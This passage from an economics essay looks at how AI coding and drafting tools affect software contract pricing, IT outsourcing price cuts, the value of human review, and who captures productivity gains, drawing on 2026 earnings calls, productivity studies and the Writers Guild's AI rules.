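The lawyers' argument is stronger for a fixed fee. A firm that agrees to review the documents for $5,000 has to finish the job even if it takes 15 hours, which would cost the firm $4,500 and leave a margin of only $500. Since the firm accepts that risk, it has a better claim to the gain when the work takes four hours. But the value of the answer sets only the most a client would pay. If several firms can produce the same answer in four hours, one will probably charge less than $5,000.

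## Software written with AI: rates, fixed prices and outsourcing contracts

Software has no equivalent of the translation discount grid. A translation buyer can compare a new text with old ones before work starts, because the source text already exists and largely determines how much there is to translate. A software project usually starts with a description of what a program should do, so there is no code to count until someone writes it.

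Counting lines of code after the work is done doesn't help much either, because a short program that does the job is usually better than a long one. A programmer who fixes a fault by deleting 200 lines has done useful work but would earn nothing for it at a price per line.

The seller usually also runs the AI tool. According to Infosys' *Q1 FY27 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), over 80,000 of the Indian company's employees use coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex, mostly on work for clients. The client receives the program and perhaps a timesheet, and can't tell from either how much of the code the tool wrote.

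Some suppliers publish the share of their code written with AI assistance. Cognizant, an American IT services company, put its share at nearly 40% in its *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). This doesn't justify a 40% discount. If coding is half of the work and the tool halves the time spent on the code it assists, the project takes about 10% less time (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5), and checking the machine's code may reduce that saving.

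### A 100-hour project

Suppose a project takes 100 hours: 30 to work out with the client what the program should do (the specification), 50 to code it, and 20 to review and test the code. An AI tool halves the coding time, but the reviewers need ten more hours because they must check code that no one on the team wrote.

| Task | Hours before | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 30 | 30 |
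| Coding | 50 | 25 |
| Review and testing | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 85 |

The project takes 85 hours instead of 100, so the neutral discount is 15%. A client who hears that AI has doubled coding speed and asks for half price would pay for only 50 of those 85 hours.

Faster coding alone can't close this gap. If the tool wrote all the code instantly and review still took 30 hours, the project would take 60 hours, a saving of 40%. Any larger saving has to come from specification and review. AI can help with those too, but somebody still has to decide what the client needs and answer for the result. Without that further cut in coding time, an increase in review from 30 to 45 hours would bring the project back to 100 hours and eliminate the saving.

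### Four contracts for the same project

At $100 an hour, the project used to cost $10,000. What happens to the 15 saved hours depends on the contract.

Under a time-and-materials contract, the client pays for hours worked and expenses. The bill falls to $8,500 and the client gets the whole saving, as a law firm's client does when the firm keeps its hourly rate. The client also pays for the extra hours if AI makes the work slower.

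Under a fixed-price contract, the client still pays $10,000, and the supplier earns about $118 for each of the 85 hours. The supplier now carries the risk that the machine's code is poor. If review takes 60 hours as a result, the project takes 115 hours and the supplier earns only about $87 an hour. A supplier that expects a long review has a reason to cut it short, which affects quality.

A client can also hire a dedicated team for a weekly or monthly fee. Suppose the team supplies 100 hours a week and finished one project in that time before AI. With AI, the fee stays at $10,000 and the saved hours go into more work, so the team finishes about 1.18 projects a week. But this assumes that team members can switch roles. If the team has only 20 hours of reviewers' time and nobody else can review, it can finish only two thirds of a project a week, because each project now needs 30 hours of review.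 The programmers would be idle two thirds of the time, and the client would get less software than before AI.

Under a price per outcome, the client pays for a result, such as $1,000 for each of ten features that passes the client's tests. The supplier earns $118 an hour if all ten pass, but $94 if two fail and go unpaid. The price may also depend on something the supplier doesn't fully control, such as whether the client's staff use the program.

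| Contract | Client pays | Supplier's revenue per hour | Use of the 15 saved hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and materials | $8,500 | $100 | lower bill |
| Fixed price | $10,000 | $118 | supplier keeps them |
| Dedicated team | $10,000 | $100 | more work for the client |
| Price per outcome, all ten features pass | $10,000 | $118 | supplier keeps them |
| Price per outcome, eight features pass | $8,000 | $94 | client pays less for a smaller result |

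These figures leave out the cost of the tool. In June 2026 GitHub switched Copilot, its coding assistant, from a flat subscription to charging by use, so this cost can now vary from project to project. If the supplier billed the client for $500 of AI use on the 100-hour project, the time-and-materials bill would be $9,000, and the client would save 10% instead of 15%. Under a fixed price, the $500 would reduce the supplier's margin.

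### How much time coding tools save

Early trials produced very different estimates of the time AI saves. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng and colleagues (2023) asked 95 programmers to write a simple web server, and those with Copilot took 56% less time. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui and colleagues (2024) studied nearly 5,000 developers doing their ordinary jobs at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Those with access to an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks, which means they spent about 21% less time per task if they worked the same hours.

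*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (METR, 2025) found that developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in large projects they already knew well, and the research group METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

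A developer who lowered a fixed price by 20% because AI seemed to save time, but then took 19% longer, would earn about a third less per hour. Under a time-and-materials contract, the client would at least see the extra hours on the bill.

METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, pointed towards a gain in speed. Developers from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less. METR thought the real gain was probably larger, because many developers kept tasks out of the study that they didn't want to do without AI. This will also make it harder to repeat a clean comparison.

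The tools in these trials are now old, and today's can complete much larger tasks on their own. But the trials are still useful for pricing because they show how much the saving depends on the task. A tool saves more on a small new program than on a change to a large program that the developer already knows.

### When the AI bill replaces wages

GitHub's rewrite of the software that runs its Copilot agent shows how far AI can shift costs. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that the rewrite took about three and a half months and produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust code. One engineer led most of the work, with support from a team. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the rewrite would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

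If an engineer costs $25,000 a month, the lead engineer's three and a half months cost $87,500, which is less than the AI bill. Five engineers working for a year and a half would have cost $2.25 million. The salary and the size of the old team are assumptions, and the $87,500 leaves out the colleagues who helped. Even so, the AI bill would be large compared with the lead engineer's pay and small compared with the cost of the old team.

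AI is unusually well suited to rewriting an existing program, because the old version already shows what the new one should do. In the 100-hour project, this would remove much of the specification work. The saving may not be the same for a program that nobody has designed yet.

An hourly rate would be a strange way to price such a job. At $100 an hour, three and a half months of one engineer's work would come to perhaps $60,000, half the AI bill. The contract therefore has to state who pays for the AI and what happens if it costs more than expected.

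Cognizant has begun to measure AI use by project or by person in tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies charge. It is also showing several clients "tokenized rate cards", which set prices along a scale from work led entirely by people to work that AI agents do mostly alone. Cognizant's chief executive, Ravi Kumar, told analysts that suppliers now compete on the number of units they need for a given result, according to MarketBeat, an investor website. A client comparing two offers would therefore have to multiply price by quantity. For example, 85 units at $110 cost $9,350, while 100 units at $100 cost $10,000.

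In *Pay For The Tractor, Not Just The Farmer*, the research firm Forrester argues that AI is equipment and that suppliers should not price it like a worker. In its analogy, a client who needs a field ploughed by lunchtime should pay for the job. Like the lawyers who criticise hourly billing, Forrester says that a supplier paid only for time has little reason to buy better equipment.

### How outsourcing contracts lower the price

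Large companies often hand their software and computer systems to an outside supplier for several years. The supplier's methods will probably improve during that time, so these contracts had rules for sharing the gains long before generative AI. *The New Outsourcing Equation*, a guide to such contracts by the law firm Morgan Lewis, lists continuous improvement, benchmarking, gain-sharing and regular price reviews among the provisions that now matter more.

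A productivity commitment is a promise to deliver the same service with less work each year and to lower the price accordingly. In HCLTech's *HCL Technologies Limited Q4 & Annual FY'26 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), an analyst said that even before AI, renewed contracts typically cut prices by 10 to 15% over their life, or about 3 to 5% a year. HCLTech's chief executive, C. Vijayakumar, replied that the effect of AI comes on top of these reductions.

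Small yearly price cuts add up. Suppose a client pays $10 million in the first year for a service that costs the supplier $8 million to provide. With a 4% cut each year, the price in the fifth year is $8.49 million. If the client demands another four percentage points a year because of AI, the yearly cut is 8% and the fifth-year price is $7.16 million. The supplier must cut the price whether or not AI saves it money. If its own costs fall by only 4% a year, they will be $6.79 million in the fifth year, and its margin will have fallen from $2 million to $370,000.

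Some suppliers are promising much more than this. Mohit Joshi, the chief executive of the supplier Tech Mahindra, told analysts that some rivals assume productivity gains of 70 to 80% over five to seven years and guarantee their prices (Ishwarbharath, Abhirami and Suresh, 2026, *AI reshapes India's IT services sector contracts*, Reuters).

If a 70 to 80% productivity gain means more output per hour, each task takes 41 to 44% less time. In the 100-hour project, that is slightly more than eliminating coding time would save. If the rivals mean 70 to 80% less time, they would have to finish the project in 20 to 30 hours, and specification alone takes 30. Suppliers could keep either promise if AI takes over enough of the work besides coding, but they bear the loss if it doesn't. Joshi called some competitors' behaviour "irrational", but a company losing contracts to cheaper rivals is likely to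 see them that way.

Benchmarking lets the client compare the price with what others pay for similar services, often through an outside firm, and ask for a reduction if the price is too high. This helps a client who can't see how much work AI saves, because the comparison can be made without knowing the supplier's hours. But if most of the comparison contracts predate the latest tools, the benchmark price will be out of date too.

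Under gain-sharing, the client and the supplier split the savings. Reuters' sources said that Cognizant and Daimler Truck agreed in February 2026 to split savings from AI this way, but didn't say what share each would get. With an equal split, if AI lowered the supplier's yearly costs from $8 million to $6 million, the client's price would fall from $10 million to $9 million, and the supplier's margin would rise from $2 million to $3 million. But the two sides first have to agree on what the work would have cost without AI, and the supplier has most of the records.

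The supplier can also take nearly all the risk. Ishwarbharath and colleagues report that HCLTech will receive nothing from the German energy company E.ON for the first year of a contract signed in June 2025. After that, payments depend on efficiency gains and business results, so HCLTech must pay for a year of work before it knows whether it will get the money back.

At Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), India's largest IT services company, about 80% of contracts in the segment covering finance, human resources and other business services are now performance-based. Results in this segment are comparatively easy to count, since an invoice, for example, is either paid or not. It is harder to agree in advance on what counts as a finished piece of software.

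### Clients who don't wait for renewal

Clients are asking for savings from AI before their contracts end, although a multi-year contract with a fixed price should let the supplier keep unexpected savings until then. *AI productivity pushes IT clients to reopen IT services contracts mid-cycle* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) describes a growing gap between how quickly AI changes the work and how long the contracts last. Salil Parekh, the chief executive of Infosys, said demands for AI productivity always come up at renewal and sometimes in the middle of a contract. The discussion starts when AI companies make progress or when clients believe a saving has become possible.

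A supplier could refuse because it has a contract, but it wants the renewal, and the client may have other work to offer or may be able to do the job itself. Industry executives told Reuters that they were losing some work entirely because customers were using AI to bring it in-house.

### What suppliers disclosed in 2026

The size of the price cuts varies with what each company measures. K Krithivasan, the chief executive of TCS, said in July that the productivity gain passed on to clients was around 10 to 15% in most places (*Transcript for Earnings Conference Call*, 2026). Vijayakumar estimated that a deal once worth $100 million would now be worth "maybe 80 million". Sandeep Kalra, who runs the mid-sized supplier Persistent Systems, told Reuters that clients wanted the same work for 25 to 30% less.

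The next table applies these cuts to the 100-hour project, which now takes 85 hours and used to earn the supplier $100 an hour.

| Price cut | Price | Supplier's revenue per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, low end at TCS | $9,000 | $106 |
| 15%, high end at TCS | $8,500 | $100 |
| 20%, estimate by HCLTech | $8,000 | $94 |
| 30%, demanded by Persistent's clients | $7,000 | $82 |
| 50%, if the client confuses coding with the whole project | $5,000 | $59 |

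In this example, the cuts reported by TCS would leave the supplier as well off as before or slightly better off. Those demanded from Persistent would need a saving of 25 to 30%. That is possible with better tools, or if the work contains more coding than the example assumes. The final cut may also be smaller than the opening demand.

The estimated declines in total revenue are much smaller. Nomura, a Japanese bank, expects AI to reduce the revenue of Indian IT companies by 3 to 4% in the year to March 2027, according to webindia123's *AI-led price deflation to drag Indian IT revenue by 3-4% in FY27* (2026). HCLTech puts the yearly decline at 3 to 5% for the services most exposed to AI, which make up about 40% of the industry and include support for existing software, traditional computer operations and customer support. It puts the decline for its own business as a whole at 2 to 3% a year.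 Vijayakumar thought prices for software development might fall somewhat faster as the models improve.

These figures are consistent because only some contracts come up for renewal each year. Large deals at Infosys last three to five years on average, so a fifth to a third of them end each year. If each renewal lowers the price by 10 to 15%, yearly revenue from existing work falls by 2 to 5%. Reopening contracts early would speed up the decline. Nomura thinks the pressure could begin to ease within two to three quarters. That would make sense once most contracts have been repriced, but a better AI model might start another round of price cuts. Krithivasan called it an ongoing process and found it hard to say when it would end.

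Suppliers can make up for lower prices by winning more work. If the price of a deal falls from $100 million to $80 million, a company has to win 25% more deals to keep the same revenue. Vijayakumar said this takes at least 25 to 30% more effort, and that HCLTech had still turned down deals worth at least $1 billion that made no financial sense. Krithivasan told analysts that clients often respond to savings by giving TCS additional work, so its revenue doesn't fall much.

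Infosys won't disclose how much AI has lowered its prices, and it reports that its prices are still rising on balance, though by less than it had expected. This seems to contradict its chief financial officer, Jayesh Sanghrajka, who said on an earlier call that productivity gains would largely go back to clients. *Has AI broken the Indian IT model*, an analysis on the website of the Indian stockbroker Zerodha, explains that new AI work earns high prices, while competition forces suppliers to give back the savings on older services. Hourly rates may also be rising while the total price of a project falls. If a supplier raises its rate by 5%, from $100 to $105 an hour, but a project takes 85 hours instead of 100, the client pays $8,925 instead of $10,000, or 11% less.

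All these executives were speaking to investors or reporters and had an interest in making the cuts sound manageable. But their companies' later results don't suggest a collapse. In April, HCLTech expected revenue to grow by 1 to 4% in the year to March 2027. By October it had raised the lower end to 2.5%, and its operating margin had risen to 18.2%, according to IANS's *HCLTech Q2 profit rises 21 pc to Rs 5,132 crore* (2026). Persistent's revenue grew by 16% in the second quarter of 2026 despite its clients' demands, while TCS, Infosys, HCLTech and Wipro grew by only 1 to 3%. A smaller supplier can accept lower prices more easily if it is taking work from larger ones, because it has less old revenue to lose.

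### What freelance developers charge

The evidence on freelancers' rates comes mostly from companies that sell freelance work, and it appears mixed. *AI Premium or AI Discount?* (Yanakiev, 2026), an article by a co-founder of the freelance platform 9am, cites figures from Upwork, a larger platform. In those figures, freelancers who do AI-related work earn 34% more per hour than those who don't. Earnings from the most complex work done with AI rose by 45% in the first quarter of 2026, while earnings from simple AI tasks fell by 28% over a year.

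The 34% figure comes from comparing different people. Someone with rare skills may have charged more before AI and also been among the first to use it. The same problem applies to the 26% premium for AI skills in software engineering that Yanakiev cites from YunoJuno, another platform. Neither figure shows how an ordinary developer's rate would change if they started using AI.

Earnings per contract depend on the size of the job as well as the rate. For creative work with generative AI on Upwork, earnings per contract fell by 13%, while the number of new contracts rose by 90%. Yanakiev thinks prices fell because the same work now takes less time, but clients may also be ordering smaller jobs. The two figures imply that total earnings rose by about 65%, but not how many more freelancers shared the money.

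Whether a higher rate makes up for the lost hours depends on how much time AI saves. In the 100-hour project, a developer who now needs 85 hours must charge about $118 an hour to earn the old $10,000. With YunoJuno's premium of 26%, the developer would earn $10,710, so the client would pay more than before AI. If AI halved the time for the whole project, the developer would need $200 an hour to earn $10,000, but would earn only $6,300 with the same premium.

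Schmalbach, in *Software Development Costs*, gives a freelancer's view of why such an increase is difficult. Tasks that used to take three or four hours now take one or two, but clients base their budgets on market rates and won't pay double for a faster developer. Schmalbach also says that AI hasn't made software cheaper, and that clients instead get more for the same money. A budget that used to pay for three features now pays for six and perhaps a seventh.

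This is one person's experience, but it shows how people can disagree about prices while describing the same market. If a $10,000 budget buys six features instead of three in the same number of hours, the developer's hourly rate and the client's bill stay the same, but the price per feature falls by half, from about $3,333 to $1,667.

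## What the remaining human part is worth

The discounts described so far are based on the time a machine saves. Other ways of valuing the person's remaining work can give a very different price, especially when the person finds nothing to correct.

### Ten minutes and no corrections

Suppose an expert who charges $300 an hour spends ten minutes reading a machine-drafted contract, changes nothing, and is liable if the contract turns out to be wrong. One could value this work by the time it took, the skill it required, its contribution to the result, or the responsibility the expert accepted.

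If the work is billed by time, it is worth $50. This penalises experience, because a junior lawyer who charged $200 an hour and needed an hour for the same check would earn four times as much.

Skill affects the hourly rate. If many lawyers could check the contract, competition would keep the rate near $300. If only a few specialists could do it and they charged $900 an hour, the same ten minutes would cost $150.

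When an expert reads a machine-drafted contract and changes nothing, the client learns that the contract is sound, but payment by edit distance counts only corrections and so values this work at zero. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 such drafts contain a serious error, each error would cost the client $50,000, and the expert finds 16 of the 20. The checks prevent losses of $800,000, or $800 a contract, although the expert leaves 984 drafts unchanged.

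The four errors that the expert misses cost $200,000, or $200 a contract. An expert who is liable for them has to charge at least $250 a contract, $200 for the risk and $50 for the time. The client would pay up to $1,000, the whole expected loss that the client avoids. The price can therefore be anywhere between $250 and $1,000, depending on bargaining and competition. A limit on the expert's liability would lower both the minimum and the maximum.

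If the machine improves, the check loses value but takes just as long:

| Drafts with a serious error | Least the expert can charge | Most the client would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 20 in 1,000 | $250 | $1,000 |
| 5 in 1,000 | $100 | $250 |
| 2 in 1,000 | $70 | $100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $60 | $50 |

At one error in 1,000, the check costs more than it is worth, even if the expert still finds four out of five errors.

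### Which tasks the machine takes

The price of skill depends on how many people can do the remaining work, and pre-filling can raise or lower that number. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) treats an occupation as a bundle of tasks, some harder than others. Each worker has to be able to do every task that the machine doesn't do, and people who can do a hard task can also do the easier ones, so the hardest remaining task determines who can take the job.

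If a machine takes over the easier tasks, workers can spend their time on the hard ones and get more done. People without the necessary expertise still can't enter the occupation, so pay rises. If the machine takes over the hardest tasks, people with less training can do the rest, and pay falls as they compete with existing workers. In the model, employment moves in the opposite direction from pay, growing in occupations that become easier to enter relative to those that become harder to enter.

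Autor and Thompson illustrate this with two kinds of clerk who both lost routine tasks to computers. Accounting clerks lost mainly simple bookkeeping and kept the tasks that involve solving problems. Inventory clerks lost some of their more demanding tasks, such as checking prices against a required minimum, and kept counting, stocking and weighing. Their hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, and the number of US jobs changed as follows:

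| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks, hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Accounting clerks, jobs | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −31% |
| Inventory clerks, hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |
| Inventory clerks, jobs | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% |

A pattern in two occupations could be a coincidence, so Autor and Thompson also compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 for 303 occupations. They scored the expertise in each task by its vocabulary, treating rare words specific to one field, such as "elasticity" in economics, as signs of expertise. A rise of one standard deviation in an occupation's score was associated with 18% higher pay, and a rise of a tenth of a standard deviation with about 5% lower employment.

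One standard deviation is a very large change, though. Electricians score only 1.3 standard deviations above proofreaders, and the average score rose by less than 0.01 per decade. Changes in expertise alone account for about 4% of the differences between occupations in pay growth and 2% of the differences in employment growth. The vocabulary score is also crude. It puts dental assistants well above electricians, who earn about $21.50 an hour, compared with $13 for dental assistants. Autor and Thompson call their evidence "illustrative rather than definitive", which seems right.

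When the number of tasks changed by 10% at a given level of expertise, pay also changed by about 3% and employment by about 14%, in the same direction. A trade can therefore lose jobs even if its remaining tasks are harder than before.

### Translators, lawyers and programmers

Autor and Thompson extend this reasoning to AI in *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026). The test for pre-filled work is whether someone with less training could do the remaining part.

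Full post-editing usually still requires a skilled translator. To notice that the machine left out "not", a person has to understand both languages, and often the subject too. The machine types and drafts each sentence, but the hardest judgements remain. If pay follows the difficulty of the remaining work, hourly pay should rise. Yet the usual Belgian discount of 40% leaves it roughly unchanged at best, and lowers it once work outside the translation program is counted.

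The falling workload may explain part of this, since translators with too few jobs cannot easily refuse a low rate. More people can also do light post-editing, because someone who writes the target language well but knows little of the source language could do much of it.

In contract review, the machine takes over work that associates used to do, and the partner still decides the difficult points. The likely result is the same as for the accounting clerks, with fewer people doing harder work at a higher average rate. The opposite is likely if the software can also reliably explain which clauses are dangerous and why, because a paralegal or the client's own staff could then do most of the remaining work. But Autor and Thompson treat certification as part of expertise, so a rule that only a licensed lawyer may sign would keep others out of the job even after it had become easy.

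Writing code is the easier part of some jobs and the harder part of others. For an engineer responsible for a large system, writing routine code takes less knowledge than reviewing the machine's code. In building simple websites, needing to know how to code kept competitors out. The theory therefore predicts higher pay for reviewing complex systems and lower pay for simple programs. Upwork's earnings figures for complex and simple AI work broadly fit this prediction.

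### When every step has to be right

Better machines lower the value of the contract check, but they can make people's work worth more in other cases. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) shows that this can happen when a product needs several steps and the qualities of the steps multiply. The name refers to the O-ring, the type of seal that failed and destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*.

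Suppose a machine identifies the clauses a client should worry about and a lawyer then negotiates them. The deal is worth $10,000 to the client if both steps succeed and nothing otherwise. A better lawyer raises the chance that the negotiation succeeds from 80% to 95%. This adds $900 to the expected value of the deal if the machine picks the right clauses 60% of the time (0.15 × 0.6 × $10,000), and $1,425 if it picks them 95% of the time.

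The expert who checks the contract repairs the machine's mistakes, so fewer mistakes leave less to repair. The negotiator does a different step, and good negotiating is wasted if the machine picked the wrong clauses. The O-ring argument does not apply directly to checking, which is much of the remaining work in translation, law and software. It applies better to the work around the checking, such as advising the client or deciding what a program should do. It can also apply to a check that the client or the law requires, because the product is worth nothing without that approval, however few errors it contains.

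Gans and Goldfarb add an effect of time. A worker who hands some tasks to a machine can spend longer on the others. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out a simple version of the model in which the quality of each task rises in proportion to the time spent on it. If a job has n tasks and a machine takes over k of them, the worker's output changes by this factor:

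**(machine's quality / worker's old quality)^k × (n / (n − k))^(n − k)**

In a simple model, a worker spends two hours on each of five tasks, the quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it, and output is the product of the five qualities. If a machine takes over two of the tasks and does them as well as the worker did, the worker can spread the ten hours over the other three, and output rises to 4.6 times its old level. If the machine does its two tasks half as well as the worker did, output still rises by 16%. If it does them 40% as well, output falls by 26%.

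These gains are probably much larger than most real work would see. A lawyer who spends twice as long on a clause rarely does the job twice as well, and someone who already gets 95% of cases right has little room to improve. The gains also depend on the worker keeping the freed time. If a law firm's client pays for four hours instead of ten, the lawyer doesn't get the other six for extra thought, and a translator whose word rate falls by 40% can't afford to spend the saved time on the same text.

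The argument can also fail if demand grows too little as workers become more productive. In Imas's example, ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each becomes able to make ten, but customers still want only ten calculators a day in total, nine workers lose their jobs. The same may happen to translators if cheaper translation does not lead clients to order much more of it.

The number of tasks left to the worker also matters. *Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec, 2021) finds that automating some steps of a task raises demand for human work on the rest, while automating all of them lowers it. Imas points out that employers have the strongest reason to automate the last human task, because doing so saves the whole wage. Someone who only checks work is in a weaker position than someone who also advises clients.

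A human check between two machine steps may be especially likely to be automated. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) found that AI is more likely to do a step if it also does the steps next to it. Handing work to a person and back takes time, so an employer may prefer a machine check even if it is slightly worse.

### Whether AI users seem to deserve less

Buyers seldom calculate expected losses, and many go by whether the worker seems to have earned the money. *People Reduce Workers' Compensation for Using Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports 11 studies in which participants decided how much to pay workers who had or had not used AI. Some of the studies described hypothetical workers, and in two of the 11 participants set real bonuses. A later version, *The AI Penalty* (2026), covers 13 studies with 4,956 participants.

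Participants consistently paid workers less if they used AI. They did so across different kinds of work and forms of employment, regardless of how good they thought the result was. They paid less because they believed that the AI user had made less effort and that the main idea or creative contribution had come from somewhere else. Workers who did the core creative work themselves recovered most of the lost pay. A contract that ruled out pay cuts reduced the penalty but did not remove it.

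If work were valued by the time spent or the amount of text written, the expert who read the contract would be valued poorly, since the reading took ten minutes and the machine wrote the text. Both measures leave out the errors the expert would have caught and the liability the expert accepted.

A lower payment may be fair. Participants who paid less may have been roughly allowing for the time saved, and the worker's hourly earnings fall only if pay drops by a larger proportion than working time.

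Other experiments suggest that saved effort is only part of the explanation. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* reports four experiments with 4,439 participants. In one, according to PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price*, 1,215 people read descriptions of employees who had received help from AI, help from a colleague or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than both other groups. Help from a colleague also saves effort, but it did not lower the ratings in the same way.

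Workers judge each other by similar standards. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers relied less on AI when the manager evaluating them could see how much they used it. Some of them later rated 20 other workers and were rewarded for correctly predicting who would do well in a second job. They could see how accurate each person had been in the first job, but still marked down those who had relied more on AI. Perhaps they credited the accuracy more to the machine than to the person.

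Some people will pay to punish AI users. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants gave up some of their own money to reduce the earnings of people who had used a language model for a task. They were not buying anything, so they had no discount to gain.

All this gives sellers a reason to hide their use of AI. The Next Web's *Bosses want you to use AI. Then they credit the AI* describes an employee whose managers began attributing all his good work to AI, which he thinks stalled a promotion. The article recommends that workers keep control of the core task and explain exactly what they did. A lawyer could do this by listing the clauses checked and the reasons for leaving them unchanged. That list would be much easier to defend than an equally accurate invoice for "ten minutes, no changes."

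Workers disagree about how AI should affect their pay. In interviews for *AI in the Workplace* (2026), two IT workers considered whether lower pay would make sense if AI shortened their hours. Another expected employers who pay for both a machine and a person to save "on the human part, not on the AI part". One saw no reason for pay to change once everyone used AI.

### The Writers Guild's rule

Hollywood screenwriters have a rule against the discount. Their union, the Writers Guild of America, negotiates minimum fees with the studios. The minimum is higher for an original screenplay than for a rewrite, because the rewriter starts with a story, characters and scenes. An earlier script can also affect who gets credit for the film, and credit affects what writers are paid when the film is shown again.

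Without a special rule, a studio could have a machine write a poor screenplay and then pay a writer only for a rewrite. Suppose the minimum were $100,000 for an original screenplay and $40,000 for a rewrite, and the machine's draft saved the writer 10% of the time an original would take. A neutral discount, which would leave the writer's hourly earnings unchanged, would be 10%. The studio would instead get a discount of 60%, and the writer's hourly earnings would fall by 56%.

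The Guild's 2023 agreement with the studios, which ended a 148-day strike, prevents this. AI-generated text does not count as source material, so the studio has to pay the writer as if the AI draft did not exist. Studios must also disclose when material they give a writer comes from AI and may not force writers to use AI tools (The A.V. Club, *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract*).

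Under the rule, a studio cannot reduce the writer's pay for the project because it supplied an AI draft, even if the draft is useful. When a good draft saves time, the writer keeps the value of that time, as a seller does under an unchanged fixed fee. A studio can still use AI to get a script sooner, but it can no longer use an AI draft to classify an original script as a rewrite.

The protection covers only minimum fees, so a writer who usually earns more can still face pressure to accept less. It also does not oblige studios to hire as many writers as before. According to *Written By*, the Guild's magazine, studios were already giving more work to fewer writers before the 2023 talks. And the rule depends on a union that negotiates for the whole trade. A freelance translator who insisted on the full word rate for a machine-translated text would probably lose the job to someone who accepted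 the discount.

The 2026 agreement, which runs until May 2030, keeps the 2023 protections. According to the Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA* (2026), studios must now also notify the Guild in writing if they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system. The Guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers, but the summary mentions no guaranteed payment.

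The agreement also introduces a minimum for "page-one rewrites", in which a writer replaces all or nearly all of an existing screenplay. It is $57,500 for a high-budget film and $31,500 for a low-budget one, more than for an ordinary rewrite. The rule isn't about AI, but it addresses the same problem, because an existing draft can leave the next writer with nearly all the work still to do. The higher minimum applies only if the contract specifies a page-one rewrite, so a writer has to recognise before signing how little of the old script is usable.

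## Who captures the gains

When a machine halves the work, four parties have a claim to the saving: the client who buys the finished product, the agency or firm in the middle, the company that supplies the tool, and the person who does the remaining work. Hollywood screenwriters have a rule that gives them the saving. Most other workers have no such rule, so their share depends on the amount of competition at each stage and on who knows how much time the machine saves.

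### One €100 job

In an illustrative example, a client pays an agency €100 for a translation. The agency pays a freelancer €60 for two hours of work, or €30 an hour, and keeps €40 for its costs and profit. A machine draft then cuts the work to one hour, which saves €30 at the old hourly rate. The machine's supplier charges the agency €2, so €28 is left to share.

If many freelancers compete for the job, pay falls to €30, because anyone who asks for more loses the work. If many agencies compete for the client, none can keep more than the old €40. If competition is weak at both stages, the table assumes that the agency and the freelancer split the €28 equally.

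| Competition | Client pays | Freelancer receives | Client's gain | Agency's gain | Freelancer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong among agencies and freelancers | €72 | €30 | €28 | €0 | €0 |
| Weak among agencies, strong among freelancers | €100 | €30 | €0 | €28 | €0 |
| Strong among agencies, weak among freelancers | €100 | €58 | €0 | €0 | €28 |
| Weak among both | €100 | €44 | €0 | €14 | €14 |

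The freelancer's gain includes the value of the free hour, so the cash payment falls in every row. In the first two rows it falls by half, so the freelancer needs twice as many jobs to earn the same income. In the first row the client pays 28% less and may order more translation, but probably not twice as much. In the second row the client pays the same price as before and has no reason to order more.

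The tool supplier earns only €2 because other companies sell similar machines. A supplier without rivals could charge nearly €30 and leave almost nothing for everyone else. The client can buy the machine and hire a freelancer directly for €32, which saves money if the client can do the agency's part of the work for less than the agency charges. This option limits how much an agency can keep, even if it has few competitors.

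### When the seller knows more

Competition works less well when the client can't see how much work the machine saved. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos model this problem for consulting firms. The client can't observe the consultant's effort, so pay has to depend on the project's result and the consultant's reported hours or costs, which are both imperfect signals of effort.

When a firm uses AI internally, hours become a worse signal, because one consultant may need two hours and a lot of computing to produce a report that takes another consultant 40 hours.

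The model's rule for weighing the two signals is:

**weight on outcome / weight on inputs = noise in cost signal / noise in outcome signal**

Noise here means variance, the square of the typical error. Suppose the typical error in judging effort is twice as large from results as from hours. The variance for results is then four times as large, so 20% of variable pay should depend on results and 80% on hours. If AI doubles the typical error for hours, the two variances are equal and the split becomes 50/50.

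The variable part of the pay should also shrink. Linking pay to a poor signal makes the consultant's income depend on luck, and the client has to pay extra for that risk. In this example, with the model's other values set to one, the variable part falls by 40% and a fixed fee makes up more of the total.

AI can also improve the outcome signal when it works in the client's own systems and records what it does. Salesforce, for example, now charges for a customer-service agent only when the software resolves a problem without human help. But measuring a result does not show what caused it. If sales rise after a consultant's advice, the cause may be the advice, a new product or a competitor's mistake. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos call this uncertainty attribution risk. If it accounts for three of the four units of outcome noise in the example, even perfect measurement raises the weight on results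 only from 50% to 57%.

### Extra profit and bargaining

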